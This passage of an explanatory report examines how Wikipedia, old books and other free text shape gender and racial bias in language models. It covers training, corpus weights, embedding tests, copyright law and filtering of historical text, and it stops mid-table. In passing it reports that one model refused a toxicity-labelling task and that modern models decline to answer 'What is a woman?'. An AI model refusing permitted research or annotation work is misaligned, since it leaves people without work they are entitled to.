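# Gender and racial bias from Wikipedia and public-domain text in language models

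## How Wikipedia and old books reach a language model

Gender and racial bias in language models is the tendency of programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write about women and men, or people of different races, in systematically different ways. For example, a chatbot may make every nurse in its stories a woman and every surgeon a man without being asked to. These programs learn from enormous collections of text, some of which is free for anyone to use. The free text includes Wikipedia, whose editors and biographical subjects are mostly men, and old, out-of-copyright books and newspapers, which reflect the prejudices of their time. Some writers argue that such text makes models biased, others that developers can clean and balance it, and others that bias mainly has other causes. Judging between these views requires a basic understanding of how text enters a model and what training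 does with it.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training starts with a network whose parameters, the numbers inside it, are random. The training program feeds the network a passage from the corpus (the collection of training text) and compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that token's probability. After trillions of comparisons, the network has learned grammar, many facts, and the habits of the people who wrote the text.

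Suppose that 100 sentences in the corpus begin "the nurse said that", and that the next word is "she" in 80 of them and "he" in the other 20. Call the model's probability for "she" *p*. For each sentence the training program charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. The average penalty over the 100 sentences is then

$$L(p) = -0.8 \ln p - 0.2 \ln(1-p)$$

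The average loss is lowest at *p* = 0.8, where it is 0.50. It would be 0.69 for a model that split the pronouns evenly and 0.64 for one that gave "she" a probability of 0.95. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportion in the text, whether its probability starts too high or too low. The formula does not depend on whether 80 is a fair figure for nurses.

The text a user reads then depends on how the software picks a word from the probabilities. If it samples in proportion to them, about 80 of 100 continuations will have "she". If it always takes the most likely word, all 100 will. Developers can also set a "temperature" that gives a result between these two. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them, which turns 80:20 into roughly 94:6. A result of 94 or 100 is called amplification, meaning that the output is more skewed than the training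 text. So if a model makes nearly all its nurses women, a researcher can't conclude from that alone that nearly all the nurses in its training text were women.

The example is simplified, because a real model doesn't keep a separate count for each phrase. It uses the same parameters for similar contexts, so sentences about midwives and doctors also change the pronoun probabilities for nurses. Those probabilities also depend on the rest of the prompt, and "he" becomes much more likely if an earlier sentence introduces the nurse as Mr Alvarez. The skewed count works as a default that determines the pronoun when nothing in the prompt does.

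Everything so far belongs to pretraining, the first and longest stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its training data along with its models. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A short "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. The result was a base model, meaning one that has not yet had post-training. A base model mainly continues text, although the midtraining tokens included some instructions with responses to prepare for post-training. Post-training then turned the base model into an assistant, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good ones. Because post-training can change how strongly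 a bias shows, a test on a base model reflects the training text more directly than a test on a chatbot.

Ai2 used the same order of stages for the five small base models in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026). It released them with 1,707 intermediate versions saved during training, which would let a researcher look for when a stereotype first appears.

### A corpus is a weighted mixture

Developers decide what fraction of the training tokens comes from each source, and these weights need not match the sources' sizes. A model can train on a small source several times if its weight is high, and on only part of a huge source if its weight is low.

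In 2018, Wikipedia could make up most of a language model's training text. Google's BERT, which learned to fill in masked words instead of continuing a text, trained on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books, according to *BERT* (2018), so about three quarters of the total came from Wikipedia. The book collection reportedly had about 11,000 titles in 16 genres, some in the public domain and some contemporary, according to *Subspace Chronicles* (2023).

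Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-3 drew most of its text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Wikipedia supplied 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion available tokens, or 0.6%. OpenAI made it 3% of the training mix, five times its natural share, because it considered Wikipedia higher quality. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the Common Crawl text. OpenAI accepted a little overfitting (learning particular passages too closely) in exchange for better training text.

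Olmo 3 shows how far Wikipedia's share has since fallen. Ettinger and colleagues count 2.51 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its textbook sister project, Wikibooks, in a pretraining mixture of 5.93 trillion, or 0.04%. Web pages make up 76.1% and academic PDFs 13.6%. The team had 3.69 billion tokens of encyclopedic text and used only part of it, while repeating the best web text up to seven times. They reasoned that a small source, even a valuable one, may have little effect at this scale and belongs in midtraining. The mixture is still in use. *SwaFlow* (November 2026) trains its models on it, with the same 0.04% share for Wikipedia.

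| Training mixture | Size | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 3.3 billion words | about 76% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens of training | 3% |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 5.93 trillion tokens | 0.04% (with Wikibooks) |

Wikipedia's share of training data has fallen because the other sources have grown. The research mixture in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) contains 3.62 billion tokens of Wikipedia, about as many as the Olmo 3 team had available, but they make up 6.0% of the mixture because it totals only 60 billion tokens. English Wikipedia has about 7 million articles and over 5 billion words, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*, and no editing drive will expand it to trillions of words.

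The 0.04% figure can't be generalized to all language models. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a data release from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, criticizes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for publishing much less about their pretraining mixtures since 2023 than they did before. Fully open models also differ from one another. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report 8.0% for "academic and wiki" text in the first phase of their model Soofi S, but this category combines Wikipedia with scholarly documents.

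### Why a small share may still matter

Wikipedia also reaches language models through synthetic text based on it. For midtraining, the Olmo 3 team collected Wikipedia passages and had another language model write questions and answers about them. This produced 3.0 billion tokens, which were 3.0% of that stage and more than the 2.51 billion tokens of actual encyclopedia text in pretraining. Droste and colleagues trained Soofi S on a synthetic collection that included Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic content, and they repeated that collection five times. If women have fewer articles, fewer of these questions and rewrites will probably be about them, though neither team checked.

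Wikipedia can also influence a model through filtering, when developers train a program to keep web pages that resemble a trusted source and discard the rest. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes a corpus with 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia and 292 gigabytes of web text that had passed a filter for resemblance to Wikipedia's style. Any preferences the filter learned from Wikipedia therefore affected about 24 times as much text as Wikipedia itself supplied. GPT-3's developers similarly filtered web text by comparing it with high-quality reference texts. Olmo 3's quality filter, however, was trained on chat conversations and plain-language explanations, with no Wikipedia among its positive examples.

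A source's influence also depends on what else the corpus contains on a subject. Sentences about nurses are everywhere on the web, so a source that makes up 0.04% of the text can hardly change which pronoun a model uses for them. A little-known chemist may have a Wikipedia article and not much else, so that article could be most of the text about her in the training data. If this reasoning is right, small sources seem to have more influence on what a model learns about particular people than on broad stereotypes.

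Experiments on mixtures suggest that a source's influence need not be proportional to its share of the training data either. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) combined a knowledge-dense source of under a billion tokens with over a trillion tokens of web text, in models of up to a billion parameters, and reported abrupt jumps in what the models learned. Before such a jump, a model may learn almost nothing from the source. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that the best number of repeats for a small source rises with the length of training and falls with the size of the source. By that rule, developers of large models should repeat Wikipedia more, but the Olmo 3 team did not. The experiments used French, German, Swahili and mathematical text, and measured how well models learned rather than bias.

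### Public-domain and openly licensed text

"Free to use" text is either in the public domain or openly licensed. Public-domain text has no copyright, either because the copyright expired or because there never was one. In the United States in 2026, that includes works published before 1931. EleutherAI stresses that the public domain is a legal status, not a licence, and that it varies by country, so a novel can be free in one place and protected in another. Openly licensed text, such as Wikipedia's, is under copyright, but its owner lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it for any purpose, sometimes on conditions such as naming the author or sharing adaptations on the same terms.

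Old books and newspapers come from the public domain, which also includes modern US government documents. Openly licensed material includes Wikipedia, much computer code and many scientific papers, nearly all of them recent. The Common Pile, an 8-terabyte collection, contains both kinds. It includes almost 300,000 public-domain books that the Library of Congress and the Internet Archive digitised, many of them with outdated text-recognition software. *Common Corpus*, a larger collection of about two trillion tokens, also combines uncopyrighted and permissively licensed text and spans a range of historical periods.

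Old books therefore matter a great deal to a model trained only on such collections, and perhaps very little to other models. The Olmo 3 mixture has no separate entry for books. Any Victorian novels in it came in as web pages or PDFs, and nobody has published a count of them.

### Two kinds of bias

Two different faults go by the name of bias, and a corpus or a model can have either without the other.

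Representation bias means that a group appears more or less often than a chosen baseline. If a model writes 100 stories about doctors and 20 of the doctors are women, women are under-represented compared with a country where half of all doctors are women. Compared with the medical profession of 1950, they would probably be over-represented. The shortage of women among Wikipedia's biographies is a representation bias.

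Stereotyping bias links a group to particular jobs, traits or roles, regardless of how often the group appears. If a model's hospital stories include as many women as men, but the women are nurses and the men are surgeons, a headcount would not reveal the bias. Adding biographies of women to a corpus corrects the headcount but may leave the link between women and nursing unchanged.

### Word embeddings and the association test

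Researchers first measured stereotyping of this sort in word embeddings, an older and simpler technology than language models. A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word. Software learns the list from the words that appear nearby, so "nurse" and "doctor", which both appear near "hospital" and "patient", get similar lists. Researchers usually measure similarity by treating two lists as directions in space and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", its direction will tend to be closer to that of "she".

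Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for this bias in word embeddings trained on Google News articles. They subtracted the list of numbers for "he" from the list for "she" to get a direction, then looked for other pairs of words that differ in roughly the same direction. The pairs they found included nurse and surgeon, sewing and carpentry, and housewife and shopkeeper. Ten people judged each pair. Nine called nurse and surgeon biased, and all ten called midwife and doctor biased. The team then removed the gender direction from words that have no gender of their own. Afterwards, the pair most often judged biased was hostess and bartender, which eight people called biased.

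Analogies make striking examples, but they don't give a single figure that one can test for statistical significance. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*, supplied one, the Word Embedding Association Test. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. The embedding version takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y* (say, men's and women's names), and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B* (say, career and family words). Each target word *w* gets a score, its average cosine with the career words minus its average cosine with the family words:

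$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The test statistic is the average score in *X* minus the average score in *Y*. Dividing it by the standard deviation of all the scores gives the effect size *d*, which for sets of equal size lies between −2 and 2. With two invented names' worth of data on each side, the calculation looks like this:

| Name | Average cosine with career words | Average cosine with family words | Score |
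|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Lisa | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The men average 0.15 and the women −0.15, so the test statistic is 0.30. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.158, gives a *d* of 1.9, close to the maximum. But four names are very weak evidence. A permutation test considers all six ways to split the four names into two labelled pairs, and only the real split gives a difference of 0.30 or more, so chance alone would produce a difference that large one time in six. With eight names on each side there are 12,870 possible splits, which makes a chance result much easier to rule out.

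*The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) recounts that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found that word embeddings placed career words closer to men's names and family words closer to women's. They also found pleasant words closer to European-American names than to African-American ones. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) later found the same racial pattern with a different, larger word list, but no clear difference in how strongly men's and women's names were associated with positive or negative emotion.

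The main embeddings in the 2017 study came from a web corpus of 840 billion words, as *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) notes, so the result can't be attributed to Wikipedia or old books in particular. The researchers also compared the embeddings with US labour statistics and found that the jobs closest to women's names tended to be those held mostly by women. Some of the associations the test measures therefore reflect who actually does which work, but a model may still describe a nurse as a woman when the text doesn't give the nurse's gender.

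*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias, so the effects may be smaller than they appear. The test is also poorly suited to modern language models, where the numbers that represent a word like "nurse" change with the surrounding sentence instead of staying fixed, as they did in the embeddings of 2017. Researchers therefore have to put the words into template sentences before running the test, as *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) explains, and their choice of template affects the results.

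## The view that legally safe text makes models biased

The word embeddings that paired "nurse" with "surgeon" came from word2vec, a toolkit that Google released in 2013 after training it on Google News articles. Google had licensed those articles from news agencies after one of them, Agence France-Presse, sued it. *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (Levendowski, 2018) begins with this episode. Other scholars had blamed biased AI on poor data, flawed algorithms and the mostly white, male workforce that builds it. Levendowski agreed, but thought that they had overlooked copyright, which affects what text a developer can safely copy.

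### From copyright risk to biased text

Training a model involves copying text, and copyright owners have the exclusive right to copy their works. When Levendowski wrote, no US court had decided whether copying for training infringes that right. Damages can reach $150,000 for a single wilful infringement, so few developers could afford to test the question in court.

Rich companies can avoid the legal risk. Facebook had nearly two billion users at the time, and its terms let it use the messages and photographs they supplied. IBM bought data, or bought the companies that owned it. A small developer can do neither, so it looks for text that is easy to get and unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Levendowski calls such text "biased, low-friction data", where friction means the cost and legal risk of access. She argues that the text with the least friction is often obviously biased, and that copyright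 law therefore gives developers a reason to train on biased text.

Levendowski's standard example is a set of 1.6 million emails from Enron, a Texas energy company that had collapsed in a fraud scandal. A US energy regulator published them in 2003. Some are still under copyright, but hardly anyone expects former employees to sue over them. Developers used the emails to train spam filters and similar software because there were almost no other large collections of real emails. Enron's staff were a poor sample of the population by region, income, race and gender. Levendowski points out that researchers have even used the emails to study gender bias.

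Public-domain books carry no copyright risk, but in 2018 most of them dated from before 1923 (the cut-off is now 1931), when the literary canon was, in her words, "wealthier, whiter, and more Western". She illustrates the problem with the word "queer", which was a slur for gay men by the 1890s and was reclaimed by gay people long after 1923. An assistant trained only on older books would not have learned the modern meaning. It couldn't give a useful answer to a teenager who asks whether she might be queer, and it wouldn't recognise the abbreviation LGBTQ. The gap will close slowly because copyright in works from 1923 to 1977 can last 95 years, so a novel from 1977 may not enter the public domain until 2073.

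Wikipedia attracts developers because it is openly licensed and easy for software to read. Levendowski cites a 2011 survey in which 8.5% of its editors were women, and notes that other researchers put the figure at about 16%. When she wrote, the article on the American football player Rob Gronkowski ran to nearly 4,000 words, while Stanleyetta Titus, the first woman admitted to the New York bar, had no article. Levendowski edits Wikipedia herself and values it highly, but she objects to using it as the only or main source of training text. Wikipedia was the main source for BERT, which came out in the same year as her article, but it makes up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's training text.

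She argues that the same legal risk stops outsiders from finding and correcting bias. Google published word2vec but not the articles it was trained on, so nobody outside the company could check which news outlets were skewed or add text to balance them. A journalist or company whistleblower who published a biased training set as evidence would also be copying it.

Levendowski supports her argument with legal reasoning and examples, not experiments. Her article covers the link between copyright law and the choice of training text, but she infers how that text affects a model. The one measured case she relies on, word2vec, fits her argument badly because Google trained it on recent, professionally edited, copyrighted journalism. She counts the articles as low-friction because Google had licences for them, but the bias came from what journalists had written and would have been there under any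 licence.

### Fair use as the remedy

Levendowski looks for the remedy in copyright law itself. The US doctrine of fair use lets people copy a work without permission if a court finds the copying fair. The court weighs four factors together: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. She argues that all four factors can favor training a model.

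When judges weigh the purpose of a use, they favour one that is "transformative", meaning it does something new with a work instead of replacing it. People read a novel for its story, but training uses it as data about how people use language. Levendowski compares this to Google Books, which copied more than 20 million books to make them searchable and won in a federal appeals court. The nature of the work often counts against anyone who copies fiction or poetry, but another appeals court had allowed the plagiarism detector Turnitin to store students' stories and poems, because comparing strings of characters has nothing to do with the creative side of the works. Courts had also accepted copying entire works where the purpose required it.

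As for market harm, she argued that a training set doesn't replace a book for its readers, and that the law doesn't entitle copyright owners to every fee they could conceivably charge. But she saw a threat in a 2018 ruling against TVEyes, a service that let subscribers watch clips of television broadcasts. The judges counted harm to any market the owner could "plausibly" exploit, and a market in training licences might qualify.

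If fair use covered training, developers could add copyrighted works that fill known gaps, and free text would make up a smaller share of the corpus. Levendowski concedes that copyrighted works aren't neutral either. She also points out a conflict in her proposal, because judges are more willing to excuse copying when the public never sees the copies, but outsiders can't check training text for bias unless they see it.

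### Who wrote GPT-3's training text

In *Who Authors the Internet?*, Kuntz and Silva (2023) of the University of Pittsburgh tried to estimate how much of GPT-3's training text women had written. GPT-3 was trained on both free and copyrighted sources. The researchers started from the mix of sources that OpenAI had published. For each source, they found a statistic on women's share of the people behind it and multiplied that share by the source's weight in the mix.

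| Source | Weight | Whom the statistic describes | Women's share | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 60% | US patent owners, Wikipedia editors and news reporters, averaged | 19% | 11.4 points |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | Reddit users | 31% | 6.8 points |
| Two book collections | 16% | Authors of recently published books | 50% | 8.0 points |
| Wikipedia | 3% | Wikipedia editors worldwide | 9% | 0.3 points |

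Kuntz and Silva admit that their total of 26.5% rests on a series of guesses, some of them very weak. They chose patents, Wikipedia and news because these were the largest categories in a filtered version of Common Crawl, but the 25 largest websites supplied only about 1% of that text. They averaged 13% for patents, 9% for Wikipedia and 37% for news, and applied the result to the other 99%. If the true figure for Common Crawl were ten points higher, the total would rise by six points.

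The 31% figure for Reddit describes the users who chose which pages to link to, and they mostly didn't write those pages. OpenAI also never disclosed which books it used. Research that Kuntz and Silva cite found that women wrote only 18% of the books published in 1960. If GPT-3's books resembled those, the total would fall to about 21%.

Even so, the table shows that Wikipedia contributes only 0.3 points to the total. If half of Wikipedia's editors had been women and the Common Crawl estimate had stayed the same, the total would have risen only to 27.7%. Most of the shortage of women comes from web pages, which are usually under ordinary copyright. The best-balanced source is recent books, which are also under copyright. Kuntz and Silva remark that a developer who wants equal authorship could get it from such books by compromising on intellectual property law. In this respect their figures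 support Levendowski's remedy, but they weaken the idea that free text is the main source of the imbalance.

Kuntz and Silva audited the authorship of GPT-3's training text but did not test the model's output. They expect a model trained on mostly male-written text to favour men's writing styles and to express women's perspectives less often or less precisely. In the studies they cite, women used more pronouns and men more common nouns, and male bloggers wrote more about politics, technology and money. Authorship is a measure of representation but weak evidence of stereotyping, since women can write stereotypes too. For example, one of GPT-3's book collections may consist of self-published ebooks. Women are over-represented among self-publishing authors, but Kuntz and Silva report others' concern that the erotica and fan fiction common in that market reinforce gender roles.

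### What the large developers did

The largest developers did not restrict themselves to legally safe text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on web pages, and Anthropic and Meta trained models on copyrighted books. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that OpenAI and Microsoft openly defend training on copyrighted books and news as fair use. Levendowski had thought it plausible, even probable, that dominant companies were already copying protected works without permission, since they could best afford to defend themselves.

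Access to copyrighted text has not been enough to remove bias from language models. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested embeddings trained on a huge web corpus and found that they associated women's names with family and men's with careers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Do language models have an issue with gender?* reports that early language models answered "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes and that modern ones refuse to answer. It describes training text that ranges from feminist blogs and health websites to men's-rights threads on Reddit. This evidence doesn't rule out an effect of free text, because training on more of it might have made a model more biased, and training on less might have reduced the bias.

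One reason is that newer text is not necessarily more balanced, as a calculation from Kuntz and Silva's figures shows. If women wrote 18% of a collection of books from 1960, adding an equal amount of text from recent books would raise their share to 34%, while adding the same amount from recent patents would lower it to 15.5%. Fair use would let developers use either, and most choose text to make their models more capable.

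Copyright risk does seem to have affected what companies disclose. According to a report by Ai2 and *The Washington Post*, quoted by Kuntz and Silva, companies avoid documenting their training text, even internally, partly because they fear finding copyrighted material in it. So Levendowski's point about outsiders being unable to inspect a corpus has held up better than her point about which text developers use.

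### Fair use in the courts

By November 2026, US courts had begun to rule on fair use in AI training but had not settled the question. Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup decided that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge also ruled for the company, but warned that such copying will often be illegal (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). Both decisions depended on the evidence in each case (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*), so other developers can't simply rely on them.

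The first ruling by a US appeals court went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, all free of copyright. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to teach the software which passages answer which questions, and took many of the questions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and the trial judge found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 of them.

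On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that decision in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that ROSS had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. The opinion also distinguishes the case from those about chatbots, because ROSS's software was not generative AI. It only returned passages from existing opinions and created no new expression.

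The case closely matches what Levendowski wrote about competition, though it did not concern bias. ROSS, the newcomer, had millions of free documents but still turned to copyrighted ones for training. Thomson Reuters owned the headnotes and could use them to train its own AI search tool. ROSS shut down its service in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

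Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with copyright owners and thinks the reasoning extends to chatbots. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Copyright lawyers expect the parties in pending AI cases to test how far it applies almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

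One of those cases combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, Hendrix reports. In one brief, Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that AI training differs from Google Books and from image search engines, and that a robust market for training licences now exists. Levendowski based her remedy largely on the Google Books and image-search rulings, and she expected the licensing market to matter little. If Stein accepts the Alliance's arguments, her remedy will be much harder to defend in his court.

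Until higher courts settle the matter, avoiding copyrighted text remains the cautious choice, and some developers have made it. A model trained only on Common Corpus or the Common Pile depends far more than GPT-3 did on the sources that worried Levendowski. Researchers have also built assistants trained only on old books, like the one she imagined. But the legal obstacle to correcting a corpus that she described for Google News does not apply to public-domain books. Anyone can inspect them, remove some or change how much weight they get in training without asking permission.

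## The view that open text can be cleaned and balanced

People who build corpora from free text agree that much of it is prejudiced, and they see this as a reason to work on it in public, where anyone can find and correct the prejudice. EleutherAI holds that research on bias and fairness is impossible without access to training data, and that a shared corpus allows controlled comparisons. A researcher who suspects that Victorian novels make a model sexist can retrain the model without them and compare the results. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-3, because the company never disclosed which books it used.

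Cleaning open text removes or alters passages that express prejudice, and balancing it changes how often groups appear and in what roles. The builders have so far put most of their effort into cleaning.

### Old text in the two main open collections

Common Corpus comes from Pleias, a company in Paris, and the Common Pile comes from EleutherAI and its partners. The two datasets contain very different amounts of old text.

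| | Common Corpus | Common Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.0 trillion tokens, about half in English | 7.6 terabytes, in English; 1.0 trillion tokens in the training mix |
| Old books and newspapers | 44% of tokens | 2.1% of the training mix (books only) |
| Wikipedia | Less than 3.7% of tokens | 8.6% of the training mix, with its sister sites |
| Models trained on it | 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters | Two with 7 billion parameters |
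| Tests reported | Grammar and common sense | Knowledge, reasoning and code |

Open Culture, the collection of old material in *Common Corpus*, holds 886 billion tokens of out-of-copyright books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. About 199 billion of these tokens come from US newspapers published between 1690 and 1963. Pleias included each document's date where it had one, so a developer can exclude documents dated before 1900 or train only on them.

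EleutherAI took its old books from four digital libraries. These books make up 7.5% of the Common Pile's text after filtering, but EleutherAI gave them low weights in the training mix for its Comma models. It repeated Wikipedia and its sister sites six times, which gave them about 200 times the share that Wikipedia has in Olmo 3. Comma's short final stage of training used none of the old books. The 2.1% figure doesn't cover all the old text, because the mix also contains patents going back to 1782 and even older court decisions.

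To decide how much weight to give each source, EleutherAI trained a separate small model on each one that was large enough and compared the models' scores on questions of knowledge and common sense. Under its size rule, one model was trained only on Wikipedia and its sister sites, and another only on books published before 1929. EleutherAI used these models only to judge quality. Testing the two for bias would isolate the effect of each source, which few studies have done.

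Both projects' evidence covers only their training text. Neither reports testing its finished models for bias or toxicity.

### Why web filters fail on old newspapers

Developers of web corpora usually look for harmful text with a word list or a toxicity classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score new text. EleutherAI checked two of its four collections of old books with a classifier trained on online comments.

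Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, explain why toxicity filters do badly on historical text. They tried an existing classifier on a sample of Common Corpus and found that it gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless uses of words like "fear" and "army". Word lists have a similar problem. In one collection of old newspapers, a word that modern lists treat as an insult to women always referred to a female dog or some other animal.

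Scanning errors also make toxic text harder to detect. Most of the old text comes from optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of pages into text and often misreads letters. A word list can't match a slur that the software has misspelled, and earlier research that Arnett and colleagues cite found that OCR errors make toxicity classifiers less accurate.

These tools also miss some biased text. Pleias' *Detoxifying the Commons* points out that some biased language was more common in past centuries, and that most classifiers were not trained on it. Many of the texts are in French, German or other languages that classifiers handle less well than English.

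Out-of-copyright text is much scarcer than web text, so when a filter wrongly removes a harmless page, a developer has fewer others to replace it with.

### Teaching a classifier to read old prejudice

Arnett and colleagues built a classifier for this material. It scores each passage from 0 to 3 in five categories of harm: bias about race or origin, bias about gender or sexuality, religious bias, bias about disability, and violence or abuse.

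| Score | What the passage does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Promotes no bias or violence, though it may mention them objectively |
| 1 | Implies a biased belief or suggests violence indirectly |
| 2 | Clearly expresses a biased belief, without much aggression |
| 3 | Promotes hatred, the superiority of one group or the loss of a group's rights, argues persuasively for a stereotype, or calls for violence |

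The scale scores a passage on what it claims, regardless of the words it uses. The human annotators were told to disregard the mere presence of slurs, so that a historian's discussion of a slur would not count as an attack.

The team used human labels for only 15 passages to choose a language model that could label the rest. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, while Claude 3 Haiku often scored too high or refused the task. Meta's Llama 3.1 came closest to the human scores, so the team used it to label two million passages in nine languages from 13 collections of old books and newspapers. They published the result as ToxicCommons. Violence was by far the most common harm. In each of the other four categories, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0.

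Running Llama on the whole corpus would have been too slow, so the team trained a smaller model, Celadon, to imitate its labels. Celadon has about 140 million parameters and a separate output for each category. It scores 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, compared with almost three and a half hours for Llama. A random sample would have contained very few harmful passages, so the team limited passages with no harm of any kind to half of the training set of about 641,000. Even so, only about 0.2% of the set, or roughly 1,300 passages, had a gender score of 3.

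On passages it had not seen, Celadon gave the same score as Llama 95.1% of the time for race and 95.5% for gender. These figures are less impressive than they look, because about 93% of the training passages had a gender score of 0, and a program that always answered 0 would do nearly as well on similar text. Arnett and colleagues therefore also report a weighted accuracy that accounts for the rarity of higher scores, which is 73.4% for race and 71.4% for gender. When Celadon is wrong, its score tends to be one point too low, so some prejudiced text gets through. All of these figures measure agreement with Llama, so if Llama misjudges an 1880s editorial and Celadon repeats the mistake, the score counts as correct.

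### Keeping, warning or rewriting

The next step adds up the five scores. A passage with a total of 3 or less stays as it is, unless one of the scores is a 3. In that case, or if the total is 4 to 6, the passage counts as mildly toxic. Llama then writes a content warning that explains what is wrong with the passage, and both go into the training text. If the total is 7 or more, Llama rewrites the passage to remove the prejudice while keeping its style and tone. Llama isn't given Celadon's scores, and it returns the original if it finds nothing wrong. Pleias reports that about 1% of the data was rewritten.

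Take an invented item from a newspaper of 1885:

> The telegraph office has engaged two young ladies as operators. Their fingers are quick, but the accounts will stay with Mr Hale, since figures call for a man's mind.

The item clearly states a belief about women without any hostility, so its gender score should be 2. Everything else is 0. The total is 2, and the passage enters the corpus unchanged and without a warning. More prejudice raises the total as follows:

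| Version of the item | Origin | Gender | Violence | Total | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed above | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Kept |
| Adds that people from across the river are careless with money | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Content warning |
| Becomes a tirade against both groups | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | Content warning |
| Also hints that someone should chase them out of town | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | Rewritten |

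No category can contribute more than 3 points, so a passage has to score in at least three categories before Llama rewrites it. Even a passage with extreme sexism and racism gets a warning at most if it scores in no other category. An editorial against votes for women would probably have a gender score of 3, since it argues for withholding a group's rights, and it would stay in the corpus in full. Arnett and colleagues deliberately chose lenient thresholds because they wanted to preserve the historical character of the text and expected both Llama and Celadon to be oversensitive at times. Other developers can set stricter thresholds.

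Rewriting has its own drawback, because it replaces what someone wrote in 1885 with language that is acceptable by a modern model's standards. It also raises a legal problem, since it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. EleutherAI kept text written by language models out of the Common Pile for this reason. The two main builders of open corpora therefore disagree about whether to include rewritten passages.

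Pleias did not show that the treatment makes models less harmful, and left that to future work. A direct test would train one model on the treated text and another on the original, then compare their output. Until someone runs that test, the pipeline's measured success is limited to Celadon's ability to find much of what Llama would flag.

### What filters remove along with the prejudice

Critics of filtering argue that it also removes harmless text by or about minorities. Word lists are the clearest case, because words for body parts, sexuality and identity appear in health advice and memoirs as well as in abuse. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that African American Language is often under-represented and misrepresented in open corpora. It notes that the word list used to filter C4, a widely used web corpus, is known to remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language.

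In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured the effect of filtering on women. They took samples of web pages, found about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in each sample, and ran seven filters over the pages. The table shows three of the filters and combines the researchers' Western and post-colonial groups.

| Filter | Men's mentions removed | Women's mentions removed | Women's share afterwards |
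|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
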